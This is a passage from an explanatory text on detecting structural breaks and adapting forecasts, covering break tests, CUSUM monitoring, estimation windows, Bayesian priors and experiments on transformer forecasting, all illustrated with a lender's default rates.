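An adviser that has underestimated progress on tests therefore can't fix its forecasts by predicting faster change for every outcome. It needs a separate rate for each outcome its users care about, and for some the historical record is short or poor. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, argues that the forecasters with the best records earned them by extending technical trends, and that politics and the economy will increasingly decide what happens next. The same forecasters have done worse in those areas, so their past accuracy may itself be a stale base rate.

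## Detecting a break and how long detection takes

Early in 2025, Todd couldn't tell whether the faster trend in AI progress would last, and a lender who sees a few bad months has the same difficulty. Some statistical tests check a finished record for a break and estimate when it happened. Monitoring procedures check each new observation as it arrives and need a rule for when to raise an alarm.

### A break at a known date

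The Chow test, which the economist Gregory Chow proposed in 1960, fits a model once to the whole record and then separately to the data before and after a chosen date. Two separate fits always match the data at least as well as one, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. It measures each misfit by the sum of squared errors (SSE):

F = [(SSE of the single fit − SSE of the split fit) / k] ÷ [SSE of the split fit / (n − 2k)]

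Here n is the number of observations and k is the number of coefficients in the model. The first bracket is the improvement per extra coefficient, and the second is the scatter that remains after the split.

Suppose a lender counts 4, 7, 3, 8, 5 and 3 defaults in the six months before a debt-relief scheme, and 9, 8, 10, 6, 9 and 6 in the six months after. The model is an average, so k is 1. A single average of 6.5 gives an SSE of 63, while separate averages of 5 and 8 give 36. F is (63 − 36) ÷ (36 ÷ 10), or 7.5. If nothing had changed, F would exceed 5 only about 5% of the time with this few observations, so the lender has fairly good evidence of a break.

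The lender has less evidence about the date of the change. Boldea and Hall (2025), in *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics*, warn that a significant result at one date may reflect a change at another. An ordinary test is also valid only if the lender chose the date without looking at the defaults. *Parameter Instability in Linear Models* gives the example of the 1974 oil shock. Economists associate it with a slowdown only because they saw output slow afterwards, so an ordinary test for a change in 1974 is invalid.

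### A break at an unknown date

In 1960 Richard Quandt proposed calculating F for every possible break date and taking the largest value. Few economists used this method for the next three decades, because nobody knew how large that value tends to be when there is no break. *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains that the usual theory doesn't apply because the date exists only if there is a break, and derives the correct distribution of the largest F.

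The required values are much larger for a search because testing many dates makes a large F more likely to occur by chance. In a corrected table that Andrews (2003) published under the same title, the 5% critical value for one coefficient is 3.79 if the analyst tests a single fixed date, and 8.68 if the analyst searches the middle 70% of the record. Both figures assume a large sample. In the loan example, the start of the scheme gives the largest F of all the dates, so a search also returns 7.5. This is above 3.79 but below 8.68, so the same twelve numbers count as evidence of a break only if the lender named the date in advance.

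Analysts usually limit the search to the middle 70% because a split near either end leaves too few observations on one side. With 20 months of data, this excludes the last three months, which matter most to a lender deciding what to do next. Hansen describes a separate test for this period, also by Andrews. It compares the model's fit on the last few observations with its fit on every earlier stretch of the same length.

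Even the correct tables can give misleading p-values. *Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, tests a model of US economic growth on data from 1962 to 2012. The largest F statistic is 6.65, above the 1% critical value of 6.02, and it points to a break at the end of 1980. Hansen tested a similar model and found the same date, with a p-value of 0.008 from the published tables. He then simulated data with no break but with the same predictors and equally uneven errors as the real data. About one in ten simulations produced a statistic as large as the real one, so the p-value rose to 0.106. The textbook's model is different and might pass this check, but its result looks less secure than the comparison with the table suggests.

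Such a simulation is called a bootstrap, and Boldea and Hall recommend always using one. The published tables assume that the data are equally variable throughout, but most macroeconomic series became much less variable after 1984. In Boldea and Hall's version, the analyst fits a model without breaks to the whole record, multiplies each error by a random number such as plus or minus one, and adds the results to the model's predictions. The analyst then tests this artificial record for a break. After 400 or 1,000 repetitions, the critical value is the value that the test statistic exceeds in only 5% of the artificial records.

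The date of a break can be even less certain than its existence. For the possible break in 1980, one standard method gave Hansen a 90% interval from 1979 to 1982. Another gave 1981 to 2011, which doesn't contain the best estimate of 1980. He found much stronger evidence that the variance of growth fell in 1983 to about a third of its earlier level, although the two methods again gave intervals of different widths for the date.

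### Several breaks

A search for one break can miss a default rate that rises and later returns to its old level, because no single split separates the high months from the rest. The economists Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron developed the standard method for records with several breaks. As Boldea and Hall describe it, the analyst first tests whether there are any breaks, up to a maximum of usually five. If there are, the analyst compares one break with two, then two with three, until another break no longer improves the fit significantly. Each test can give a false alarm, so Boldea and Hall suggest a 1% significance level for each of the five tests, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5% or less.

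Locating several breaks at once is difficult because there are so many possible combinations of dates, about 2.5 billion for five breaks in 200 quarters of data. Bai and Perron (2003), in *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models*, avoid trying them all by using dynamic programming, which builds the solution to a large problem from solutions to smaller ones. The program first calculates how well the model fits each of the roughly 20,000 possible unbroken stretches of data. The best way to place two breaks must include the best way to place one break in the data before the second, so the program can reuse its earlier results at each step.

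Indicator saturation allows for a break at every date and then discards most of them. For each date, the analyst adds a variable that is zero before that date and one from then on. Its coefficient measures a location shift at that date. There are too many variables to estimate all the coefficients at once, so the usual program enters the variables in blocks, keeps the significant ones from each block and tests those together. Hendry and Santos's automatic test of the Lucas critique used a version in which each variable marks a single date. If the program tests 100 irrelevant dates at the 1% level, it will keep about one false break.

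*Bayesian Indicator-Saturated Regression* (Konrad, Vashold and Crespo Cuaresma, 2026) calculates a probability for each date instead. The method first gives every candidate break a 50% chance of being real. It sets the size of a false break to exactly zero and assumes that a real one is unlikely to be tiny, so it rejects weak signals. It then samples many combinations of breaks, favouring those that explain the data well, and a break's probability is the share of samples that contain it. Because neighbouring dates are hard to tell apart, the method can also report a window of two or three periods, but it requires a higher probability for a window than for a single date.

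Konrad and colleagues compared their method with the older one on simulated data with ten series of 30 periods each. When four of the series had one break, the methods did about equally well. When eight had breaks, including four with two each, the new method stayed accurate but the older one became much less accurate, even for breaks more than three times the typical size of the errors.

Konrad and colleagues also applied both methods to road transport emissions in 15 European countries from 1995 to 2018. The Bayesian version confirmed most of the large reductions that an earlier study had found and detected others, including one in France between 2002 and 2005 and one in Italy between 2007 and 2010. They linked these to climate policies of the time but made no strong causal claim, since something else may have changed in the same years. An analyst can also start with dates from outside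 the data, for example by asking a language model when relevant laws changed.

### Why a monthly test raises false alarms

All these tests assume that the analyst runs them once. *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, explains that anyone who keeps repeating a 5% test will eventually find a change that isn't there. If a lender ran such a test every month on that month's loans alone, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 46% in a year and 95% in five years.

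Most analysts would add each month's data to the old data and test the whole record again. Successive tests share most of their data, so false alarms build up more slowly, but Chu, White and Stinchcombe (1996), in *Monitoring Structural Change*, point out that the probability of at least one still eventually reaches 100%. They proposed two procedures that allow for repeated testing. One tracks how the model's estimates change with new data, and the other adds up the model's forecast errors. Both keep the total chance of a false alarm near the chosen level however long monitoring continues. How long detection takes depends on the size and timing of the break and the amount of noise.

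### The CUSUM score in the loan example

A simpler procedure for the lender is the CUSUM (cumulative sum) score, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial inspection. After each outcome, the lender updates the score S:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + log-likelihood ratio)

Each loan outcome adds its log-likelihood ratio to a running score. The ratio compares the outcome's probability at the default rate the lender fears with its probability at the rate the adviser learned. If these rates are 10% and 5%, a default adds ln(0.10/0.05), or 0.693, and a repayment adds ln(0.90/0.95), or −0.054. The score never falls below zero, because otherwise a long good period could push it so low that a later break would take longer to detect. The lender raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold, here ln(10,000), or 9.21.

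While the true rate is 5%, the score falls by an average of 1.67 per 100 loans, so it keeps returning to zero. If the rate rises to 10%, the score rises by an average of 2.07 per 100 loans. Detection then takes about 450 loans on average (9.21 divided by 2.07 per 100 loans), or four and a half months at 100 outcomes a month.

| Default rate after the break | Rate the score is designed to detect | Average gain per 100 loans | Loans until the alarm |
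|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.07 | About 450 |
| 20% | 10% | 9.54 | About 97 |
| 20% | 20% | 13.98 | About 66 |

Large breaks are quick to detect, especially if the lender has designed the score for them, but small ones can take very long. If the rate rises only to 8%, the score designed for 10% gains 0.57 per 100 loans and needs around a year to reach the threshold, although the lender loses money at any rate above 7%. Below about 7.2%, the score falls on average, and only a run of bad luck will set off the alarm.

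### What the threshold guarantees

Recent work on anytime-valid methods, which remain reliable however often the analyst checks the data, shows how the threshold limits false alarms. *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) studies scores that add up the evidence for a break at each possible past date. If the threshold for this total is A, the average wait for a false alarm is at least A observations, and the chance of one within the first m observations is at most m/A. The same limits apply to the CUSUM score, which uses only the date with the most evidence and so can't raise an alarm earlier than the total would. With a threshold of 10,000 and 1,200 loans a year, the chance of a false alarm in the first year is at most 12%.

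The limit on early alarms matters because the average wait for a false alarm can be long even when early ones are common. A procedure that raised a false alarm immediately half the time, and otherwise waited 20,000 loans, would also average 10,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) therefore adds limits on false alarms within fixed periods to the usual requirement on the average. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (2026) shows that methods of this type can't reach a long average wait by concentrating false alarms at the start and balancing them with a few very long waits.

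These guarantees are minimums, and the loan example far exceeds them. By a standard approximation, the lender would see hundreds of thousands of loans before a false alarm. A lender willing to accept one false alarm in 10,000 loans could lower the threshold to about 5 and detect the doubling in two to two and a half months instead of four and a half.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Chiu, Hayes and colleagues (2018), in *A New Approach for Detecting Shifts in Forecast Accuracy*, argue that the usual tests limit false alarms so tightly that they often miss real failures in small samples. They propose considering the harm from a missed break when choosing the false alarm rate. A false alarm may take up a few days of an analyst's time, while each month of delay means another hundred loans made at a loss, so the lender should probably accept more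 false alarms than a researcher would.

A lender could instead limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm. *Non-partitioned e-detectors* does this by giving each possible break date a weight, with all the weights adding up to no more than one. Later dates get very small weights, so detecting a break at a later date takes stronger evidence. With a 5% limit and weights that fall with the square of time, the lender would need roughly eight months to detect a doubling after one year of monitoring, and more than ten months to detect one after ten years.

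### Waiting for the outcome

The four and a half months begin when the first affected outcomes arrive. Suppose the lender needs a year to learn whether a loan has defaulted, and the higher default rate applies only to new loans. The alarm then comes 16 and a half months after the break. By then the lender has made 1,650 loans on outdated advice, and can expect 165 of those borrowers to default instead of about 83. The lender would detect a recession sooner if it also affected existing borrowers, because some of their outcomes are already due.

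The lender could shorten the wait by monitoring missed first payments instead of defaults. But this works only while missed payments predict defaults as they used to, and a debt-relief scheme can change that relationship. During the student-loan pause, missed payments didn't appear in credit records.

### Probabilities instead of an alarm

Bayesian online change-point detection, which Ryan Adams and David MacKay described in 2007, assigns a probability to each possible length of the current regime. When a new month's data arrive, the method allows for each possible regime either continuing for another month or ending in a break. It raises the probability of the lengths that predicted the new data well and lowers the others. Forecasts can then weight each length's prediction by its probability, so the adviser doesn't have to commit to one break date.

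Suppose the lender's adviser assumes a 2% chance of a break in any month, after which any default rate from zero to 20% is equally likely. The next three months each bring ten defaults from 100 loans. Ten defaults are about three times as likely after a break as at the old rate of 5%, so the first month raises the probability that a break has occurred to only 6%. The second month raises it to 29% and the third to 72%.

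This seems faster than the CUSUM score, but 72% is a much lower standard of evidence. The result also depends on how often the adviser expects breaks. If it assumes a chance of 0.2% a month instead of 2%, the same three months of data give a probability of about 20%. Few lenders have seen enough breaks to know which assumption is better, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the decision changes.

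### When a break doesn't affect the forecasts

Rossi argues that a forecaster shouldn't test for breaks in a model's parameters at all, because such breaks are neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasts to get worse. In her simplest example, the outcome is β (beta) times some predictor plus a random shock, but the forecaster's model leaves the predictor out. Then

average squared error = variance of the shock + β² × variance of the predictor

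If β doubles from 1 to 2 while the variance of the predictor falls from 4 to 1, the last term stays at 4. The relationship has changed, but the forecasts are as accurate as before. If β stays at 1 and the variance of the predictor rises from 1 to 4, the average squared error rises by 3 although the relationship hasn't changed.

Rossi recommends measuring forecast accuracy directly, in a window that moves through the record, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average over the whole record. Inflation forecasts by the Federal Reserve and by professional forecasters were too low in the 1970s and then too high for about two decades. A traditional test over the whole period found no bias in either set of forecasts, with p-values of about 0.8. When Rossi repeated the test in moving windows and corrected for testing many windows, she found clear evidence of bias in both sets.

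Rossi's advice suits an adviser that only forecasts. An adviser that also predicts the effects of a new policy still needs to check whether its parameters have changed. Rossi acknowledges a related argument by the economist Francis Diebold that tests on the full record may be better for examining a particular feature of a model.

The forecast breakdown test puts a similar idea into a single number. Giacomini and Rossi (2005), in *Detecting and Predicting Forecast Breakdowns*, define the surprise loss as the loss on a new forecast minus the average loss on the data used to fit the model. If the model still works as expected, surprise losses should average about zero. The test statistic is

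t = √n × average surprise loss ÷ σ

where n is the number of new forecasts and σ (sigma) measures how much the losses vary, with an allowance for the limited data used to fit the model. A value above 1.645 indicates a breakdown at the 5% level.

In the loan example, the squared error of a 5% prediction averages 0.0475 on the old loans. If 10% of the next 100 borrowers default, it averages 0.0925 on the new loans. The average surprise loss is the difference, 0.045, and σ is about 0.2, so t is about 2.2. A single month could be enough if the lender planned the test in advance and runs it only once. Repeating the test every month would again produce false alarms.

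Giacomini and Rossi's forecast breakdown test compares how well a model forecasts new data with how well it fitted past data, without estimating the model again. Many break tests re-estimate the model, so they can mistake a change in the predictors for a change in the relationship. The forecast breakdown test can also be better at detecting recurring breaks, though ordinary break tests are better at detecting permanent ones. Using American data, Giacomini and Rossi found some evidence that inflation forecasts based on the Phillips curve had broken down. They linked this to volatile inflation and changes in the Federal Reserve's behaviour, and suggested using such variables to predict future breakdowns.

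The standard version of the test signals a break only when losses rise. If the default rate fell from 5% to 2%, the squared error would fall too and the test would not detect the change, even though the lender might be turning away good borrowers because of an outdated estimate. Giacomini and Rossi suggest testing in both directions when an unexpectedly small error is also harmful.

The choice of break test may matter less than the choice of what to monitor. Giacomini and Rossi (2014), in *Forecasting in Nonstationary Environments*, report a finding by Graham Elliott and Ulrich Müller that most break tests perform similarly whatever form the change takes.

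### Alarms on inputs and alarms on outcomes

A lender can monitor its applicants as well as its defaults. Suppose the share of applicants with insecure jobs rises from 10% to 60%, which is one way the overall default rate could reach 10%. A CUSUM score designed for this change, with the same threshold of 9.21, would raise an alarm after about 12 applications. The lender would have its alarm within days, without waiting for any loan to end.

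| What changes | Alarm on applicants | Alarm on defaults |
|---|---|---|
| More applicants have insecure jobs | After about 12 applications | After about 450 outcomes |
| Everyone becomes twice as likely to default | Only by chance | After about 450 outcomes |
| Job security stops making a difference | Only by chance | After about 450 outcomes |
| More applicants come from a new city, with the same risk | Soon, if the lender monitors the city | Only by chance |

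An input alarm can therefore go off quickly over a change that doesn't matter to the lender, and it misses any change in how applicants' characteristics relate to default. An outcome alarm responds to what the lender cares about, but it may come too late to prevent much of the loss.

The Epic Sepsis Model illustrates both weaknesses. A hospital could count the model's alerts every day without knowing which patients had sepsis, so tracking the share of patients with an alert would have revealed a change within weeks of the first COVID-19 case. But the count couldn't show whether the extra alerts were wrong. To find out, hospitals would have had to check patients' diagnoses, and treatment prompted by the alerts could have changed some of the outcomes.

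An input monitor tracking credit records would have raised no alert during the student-loan pause, while clean records were becoming less informative. It would have raised one only when they were becoming informative again.

For Google Flu Trends, the outcomes arrived within about two weeks, and the estimates were too high almost every week from August 2011. Suppose somebody had scored each week's estimate from then on as too high or too low, and had used a CUSUM with the lender's threshold, designed to detect a rise from 50% to 90% in the share of estimates that were too high. The alarm would have come after about 22 weeks, or 24 with the reporting delay, a year before Nature reported the problem. Errors in neighbouring weeks were similar, which makes false alarms more likely than the threshold implies, but even a threshold twice as high would have raised an alarm by the summer of 2012.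 The long delay in this case therefore came from a lack of monitoring rather than the limits of statistics.

A lender with alarms on both inputs and defaults could investigate when an input alarm goes off, but wait for outcomes before changing its estimates. It should also limit the number of alarms or raise their thresholds. With 50 inputs and a yearly false alarm risk of up to 12% for each, it could expect as many as six false alarms a year. Adding ln(50), or 3.9, to each threshold brings the combined risk back to at most 12%, but the same increase would delay the alarm on defaults by about 190 loans.

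When the alarm on defaults goes off, the lender still has to estimate the new default rate from only a few hundred recent loans. Those loans will tend to overstate the rate, because an unlucky run of defaults makes the score reach the threshold sooner.

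## How much old data to keep after a suspected break

After an alarm, the lender could carry on as before, discard its 2,000 old loans or combine them with the new ones. The right choice depends on how likely it is that anything changed, how large the break would be and how many new outcomes the lender has.

### Why forecasts keep missing in the same direction

The economists Michael Clements, David Hendry and Jennifer Castle have long argued that a run of bad forecasts is usually caused by a location shift, a lasting change in the average, rather than by a bad model. *An Overview of Forecasting Facing Breaks* (Castle, Clements and Hendry, 2016) uses the term "forecast failure" when forecasts become significantly worse than expected from the model's past record.

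A model can leave out important variables without failing in this sense. Suppose the lender's adviser has no data on which borrowers have secure jobs. Its predictions for individual borrowers are less accurate than they could be, but as long as nine in ten borrowers have secure jobs, its predictions of the overall rate are right on average and its errors are no larger than before. Castle and colleagues show that even a model that matches the process exactly will fail after a location shift. If every coefficient in their basic model changes but the average outcome stays the same, the forecasts become noisier but not systematically too high or too low.

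The errors persist because many models pull their forecasts back towards the old average. Suppose the monthly default rate averages 5%, and half of any departure from the average carries over into the next month. The best forecast is then

next month's rate = old average + ρ × (this month's rate − old average)

where ρ (rho) is the share that carries over, here 0.5. Now the average rises to 10%. In a month with 10% defaults, the model expects half of the rise to fade and predicts 7.5%. The next month brings about 10% again, and the model again predicts 7.5%. Its average error is

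(1 − ρ) × (new average − old average)

which is 2.5 percentage points every month until somebody re-estimates the average.

American GDP forecasts from around the 2008 recession show the same pattern. Castle and Hendry, in *Seeing into the Future*, plot many successive forecasts, each covering the next eight quarters. The forecasts kept heading back to the old growth path while GDP fell away from it, so on the chart they stick out from the GDP line like a hedgehog's spines.

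### Corrections that drop the old average

Intercept correction adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. If last month's forecast was 2.5 points too low and the model forecasts 7.5% for this month, the adviser adds 2.5 points and predicts 10%. Lucas saw forecasters make such adjustments.

Differencing works with changes instead of levels. In the example, the forecast becomes

next month's rate = this month's rate + ρ × (this month's rate − last month's rate)

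The old average has dropped out of the equation, so the forecast no longer reverts to it. The model still uses the ρ estimated from the old data. Castle and colleagues show that differencing a fitted model in this way gives the same forecast as adding the model's latest error to its original forecast.

Both methods make forecasts noisier when nothing has changed, because the latest error is then pure chance and the correction adds it to the next forecast. If the model is right and its errors are independent, the variance of the forecast error doubles, and the typical error grows by about 41%. Adding the average of the last four errors instead increases the typical error by only 12%, but the correction takes four months to catch up with a break.

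A correction can also backfire if the latest figure is wrong. Castle and colleagues point out that a break that has produced only one data point looks exactly like a measurement error, although the two call for opposite responses. If a clerk recorded ten defaults when there were only five, the lender should ignore the jump.

### British GDP and unemployment after 2008

Castle and colleagues tested these methods on the British recession that began in 2008. They fitted models to data up to the end of 2007 and forecast annual GDP growth one quarter ahead until mid-2011. A model based only on past growth had a typical error (the root mean squared error) of 1.65 percentage points, and its forecasts were 1.13 points too high on average. Intercept correction reduced the typical error to 0.98 points and the average overestimate to 0.10.

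For yearly unemployment from 2009 to 2014, correction made the forecasts worse. The table gives typical errors in percentage points.

| Forecasting method | GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| Model with several variables | 2.04 | 0.90 |
| Same model after differencing | 1.14 | 1.10 |
| Repeating the latest value | 1.61 | 1.00 |
| Average of all methods tested | 1.16 | 1.00 |

British output fell by 6%, but unemployment rose only from 5.5% to 8%. In the early 1990s, a 2% fall in output had raised unemployment from 7% to 10%. The unemployment models used the gap between the real interest rate and economic growth. Growth collapsed, but the Bank of England also cut interest rates sharply. Castle and colleagues suggest that these two shifts largely cancelled out, which would have left no shift in average unemployment to correct for.

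The unemployment comparison covers only six forecasts. In the late 1940s and the late 1970s, when average unemployment did shift, the robust methods beat the ordinary models. At the start of a recession, a forecaster doesn't know which of these episodes it will resemble.

Describing past breaks closely doesn't guarantee good forecasts either. In *Improving models and forecasts after equilibrium-mean shifts*, Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2024) fitted two models to monthly British GDP for 2019 and 2020, which included the first COVID-19 lockdowns. The model with seven adjustments for the breaks fitted the data closely, but it forecast the next 18 months much worse than the model with none, which had fitted very badly. Leaving out a break pushes the estimate of ρ towards 1, and when ρ is 1, the average error in the equation above is zero. The model with adjustments allowed the level of GDP to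 shift but kept ρ fixed. Letting ρ change at the same dates can improve such forecasts a lot.

### When old loans still help

To estimate a base rate, the lender has to choose an estimation window, the stretch of past data used to fit a model. The obvious choice is to start the window at the break. Pesaran and Timmermann (2006), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, showed that including older data is often better. Old data bias the estimate but reduce its random variation, and both contribute to its error:

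mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose the default rate has risen from 5% to 10% and n new outcomes have arrived. An estimate from the new loans alone has no bias and a variance of 0.10 × 0.90 ÷ n, or 0.09 ÷ n. Pooling all the loans leaves hardly any variance, but the 2,000 old loans far outnumber the new ones, so the bias is nearly the full five points. The two methods are about equally accurate when the variance of the first, 0.09 ÷ n, equals the squared bias of the second, 0.05², which gives n = 36. An exact calculation, which allows for the new loans in the pool, gives 37.

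A weighted average of the old rate and the new one beats both. The best weight on the old rate is approximately

variance of the new estimate ÷ (variance of the new estimate + squared size of the break)

After 100 new loans this is 0.0009 ÷ (0.0009 + 0.0025), or about a quarter. The table shows the typical error of each method in percentage points.

| New outcomes | All loans pooled | New loans only | Best weighted average | Weight on the old rate |
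|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 9.5 | 4.4 | 78% |
| 37 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 49% |
| 100 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 26% |
| 400 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 8% |

Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derived the best weights for more general models. After an abrupt break, all observations from the same regime get the same weight. In the loan example, each of the 100 new loans counts about 56 times as much as an old one. If the process changes a little all the time, the best weights decline gradually as observations get older.

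Old data are more useful after a small break. If the default rate had risen only to 7%, the new loans alone would need about 180 outcomes to beat the pool, compared with eight if it had risen to 20%. Pesaran and Timmermann found that old data also help more when outcomes become more variable at the break, as they do when a default rate rises from 5% to 10%.

The best weight depends on the size of the break, which the lender is still trying to estimate. Pesaran and Timmermann therefore suggest trying windows of many lengths and checking how well each would have forecast the most recent observations. The lender can then use the window that forecast best, which works well after a large, clear break, or average the forecasts from all the windows, which is likely to work better after a small one.

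A smaller squared error doesn't always lead to a better decision. With 37 new loans, the pooled estimate is as accurate as the estimate from the new loans alone, but it is about 5.1%, below the break-even rate of 7%, so the adviser keeps recommending loans that lose money. The pooled estimate would pass 7% only after about 1,330 new outcomes, more than a year after the first ones arrived. With 100 new loans, the best weighted average would be about 8.7%, and the adviser would recommend stopping.

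### Waiting for an alarm or averaging over windows

A forecaster can wait for an alarm before changing the model, or always use a method that adapts to breaks. Eklund, Kapetanios and Price (2013), in *Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change*, compared these approaches in simulations and on 94 British and 97 American quarterly series. Their monitoring method uses the full record until an alarm, waits for some new data, and then gradually shifts weight to a model fitted only to data since the alarm. The other methods don't look for breaks. A rolling window uses only the latest observations, fading weights count recent observations more, and forecast averaging combines forecasts from every window ending today.

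The table shows each method's typical error divided by that of a model fitted to the full record, so a figure below 1 is an improvement. The ranges cover averages for two periods in Britain and three in the United States.

| Method | Simulation, no break | Simulation, largest break in the average | British series | American series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.97–0.98 | 0.99–1.01 |
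| Forecast averaging | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.95–1.03 |
| Short rolling window | 1.09 | 0.58 | 0.93–0.96 | 1.00–1.03 |
| Fast-fading weights | 1.25 | 0.58 | 1.03–1.05 | 1.15–1.31 |

Monitoring for breaks reduced the British forecast errors by only 2–3%, because it reacts late and misses small breaks. Averaging forecasts reduced them by 8–10%, and raised errors by only 1% in simulations without a break. Giving older data rapidly declining weight performed as well as any other method after the largest simulated break, but on one American series its error was almost 16 times that of the model fitted to the full record.

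How much these methods help depends on how common breaks are. Eklund and colleagues found breaks in 33 of the British series but only six of the American ones. For the American series, even forecast averaging slightly increased the average error in one period. They describe monitoring as the cautious choice. It increased the error of no British series by more than 5%, while averaging increased one by 30%. But monitoring increased the error of one American series by 62%.

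Forecast averaging looks like a sensible standard method for an adviser that tracks many base rates and can't investigate each one, but it can be slow to adjust after a break when the old record is long. Suppose the lender averages the default rates from its last 100 loans, its last 200, and so on back to the beginning. After 100 new loans at a 10% default rate, the average is only 5.9%. It passes 7% in the fourth month, about when the strict CUSUM alarm would go off.

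Two papers from 2026 describe methods for choosing the window from the data. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) studies models that summarise hundreds of economic series in a few common factors. Its method first estimates the model's current coefficients, allowing them to change steadily over time. It then picks the window whose forecast is closest to the one those coefficients imply. In simulations with an abrupt break halfway through the record, the method's typical error was 44–48% of the error from using the full record. Without a break, it was 100–104%. The simulated breaks were very large, with some coefficients tripling, so real gains are likely to be smaller.

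*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) tests another method on real data by forecasting the size of rare large losses on the S&P 500 share index. The method keeps the longest window whose estimate doesn't fit recent data significantly worse than the estimates from shorter windows. From the end of 2006 to October 2025, its average forecast loss (lower is better) was 2.264, about 4% below the 2.357 of a fixed 250-day window and 7% below the 2.445 of the full history. But an earlier adaptive method did better in 2008 and during COVID-19, and a fixed 750-day window did slightly better when the United States raised tariffs in 2025.

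### When the old rate deserves to survive

All these calculations for the lender assume that the default rate has really changed, but most bad months are just bad luck. Suppose the lender suspects a break whenever nine or more of a month's 100 loans default. This happens in 6.3% of months at the old rate of 5%, and in 68% of months at a rate of 10%. Bayes' rule combines these figures with the prior, the chance of a break before anyone has seen the month's count:

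odds of a break after the alarm = prior odds × (68% ÷ 6.3%)

A bad month therefore multiplies the odds of a break by about 11. If breaks happen once every five years on average, the prior chance that one happened in a given month is 1 in 60, and a bad month raises it to only 15%.

The lender can then weight the two default rates by their probabilities. A 15% chance of a 10% rate and an 85% chance of a 5% rate give an expected rate of 5.8%, so lending is still profitable. It stops being profitable when the chance of a break passes 40%.

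| Chance of a break before the bad month | Chance after it | Expected default rate | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 60 | 15% | 5.8% | Keep lending |
| 5% | 36% | 6.8% | Keep lending, but only just |
| 20% | 73% | 8.6% | Stop |

The 40% limit reflects the cost of each mistake. Stopping needlessly gives up a margin of two percentage points, while lending after a break loses three, so the limit is 2 ÷ (2 + 3), or 40%. Konrad and colleagues use the same principle to decide which breaks in a historical record to report, weighing the harm of a false report against that of a missed break.

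Old data should carry weight because there are many of them, but if the bad months continue, the estimate should soon move away from the old rate. Even with a prior of 1 in 60, a second month with nine or more defaults raises the chance of a break to 66% and the expected default rate to 8.3%.

A CUSUM alarm rests on more evidence than one bad month, but how far the lender should trust it still depends on the prior, meaning how often breaks are expected. With the lower threshold of about 5, the lender gets one false alarm per 10,000 loans, or three per 30,000. If a break happens every five years, or every 6,000 loans, those 30,000 loans will also bring about five real alarms, so an alarm is a good reason to stop lending. If a break happens only every 25 years, they will bring just one real alarm. The expected default rate after an alarm is then about 6.3%, and the lender should wait for more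 outcomes. With the stricter threshold, false alarms are so rare that nearly every alarm would be real in either case.

People can easily persuade themselves that this time is different, since almost any bad month has a plausible explanation. A news story about struggling households is evidence of a break only if such stories are more common before real breaks than at other times. The lender can check this by counting how many of its earlier scares turned out to be lasting changes. The count should include the scares that came to nothing, which people are more likely to forget.

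Some news does justify a higher prior. Castle and colleagues distinguish the ordinary forces in an economy from "break drivers" such as new laws, wars and natural disasters. Their conditions for forecasting a break are demanding, including that the relevant information is available in time and that the model already uses it, but raising a prior requires much less. If a debt-relief law has just taken effect, the lender might reasonably start with a 1 in 5 chance of a break instead of 1 in 60, and a single bad month is then enough to stop lending.

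The frequency of breaks is also a base rate that can go out of date. A lender that counted one break every five years during a calm period, but has seen three in the past two years, should raise its prior probability of a break before the next alarm.

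## How trained AI models perform in a new regime

A lender can adjust a simple model by hand, choosing how quickly to discard data on old loans and how much evidence to require before concluding that a break has occurred. A large neural network might learn to make these adjustments itself if its training data contained enough breaks. Researchers have tested this on simulated economies, artificial data and real events. The models did best when the new regime resembled those in their training data.

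### A new policy rule in a simulated economy

In *Can a Transformer “Learn” Economic Relationships?*, Arpit Gupta and Alex Imas tested Lucas's argument on a transformer, the type of neural network behind chat assistants. They trained it on data simulated from a New Keynesian model, a standard model of an economy in which prices adjust slowly and people look ahead. They then had it predict output, inflation and interest rates under policy settings that were not in the training data.

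Over 50 periods, the forecasts nearly matched the true values, though they slightly understated the most extreme peaks and falls. Gupta and Imas then applied single shocks, such as a jump in firms' costs or a surprise from the central bank. The transformer generally predicted the initial direction of the effects correctly, and their size roughly so. But the predicted effects swung too much over time, and some changed sign when they shouldn't have. A central bank relying on these predictions could raise interest rates for good reasons and still be wrong about when inflation would fall.

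For comparison, Gupta and Imas fitted the kind of equations Lucas criticised, which predict each variable from past values. These equations had a mean squared error about ten times the transformer's and greatly overstated the effects of shocks.

The transformer had an advantage in this comparison because it received the simulated economy's parameters and the shocks in each period. The equations had only past data, as an economist advising a real central bank would. Gupta and Imas later ran a second experiment in which the transformer saw only the past values of the three variables. Its forecast errors were still much smaller than those of a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating hidden conditions from noisy data. However, Gupta and Imas report only forecast errors for this version, so it is unclear whether the transformer could predict the effects of policy without the extra information.

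The simulated economy also follows the same equations under every policy. In Lucas's terms, behaviour θ depends on the policy rule λ, and a network trained on enough pairs of λ and θ can estimate θ for a new λ of the same kind. A lender's records, however, usually cover only one or two rules. If people start responding to rules in a new way, perhaps because they now hear about relief schemes within hours, even a well-estimated θ(λ) will be out of date. Gupta and Imas accept that their results may not extend to other economic models or to a complete change of regime, though they aren't confident that economists' own models would do better.

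Dubey, Gupta and Agarwal (2026) have designed a harder test in *Grounding Large Language Models in DSGE Simulators for Policy Generation and Forecasting*. A language model learns to set policy in some simulated economies and then has to set policy in one with different equations. They have not yet reported the results.

### Adjusting to a break without retraining
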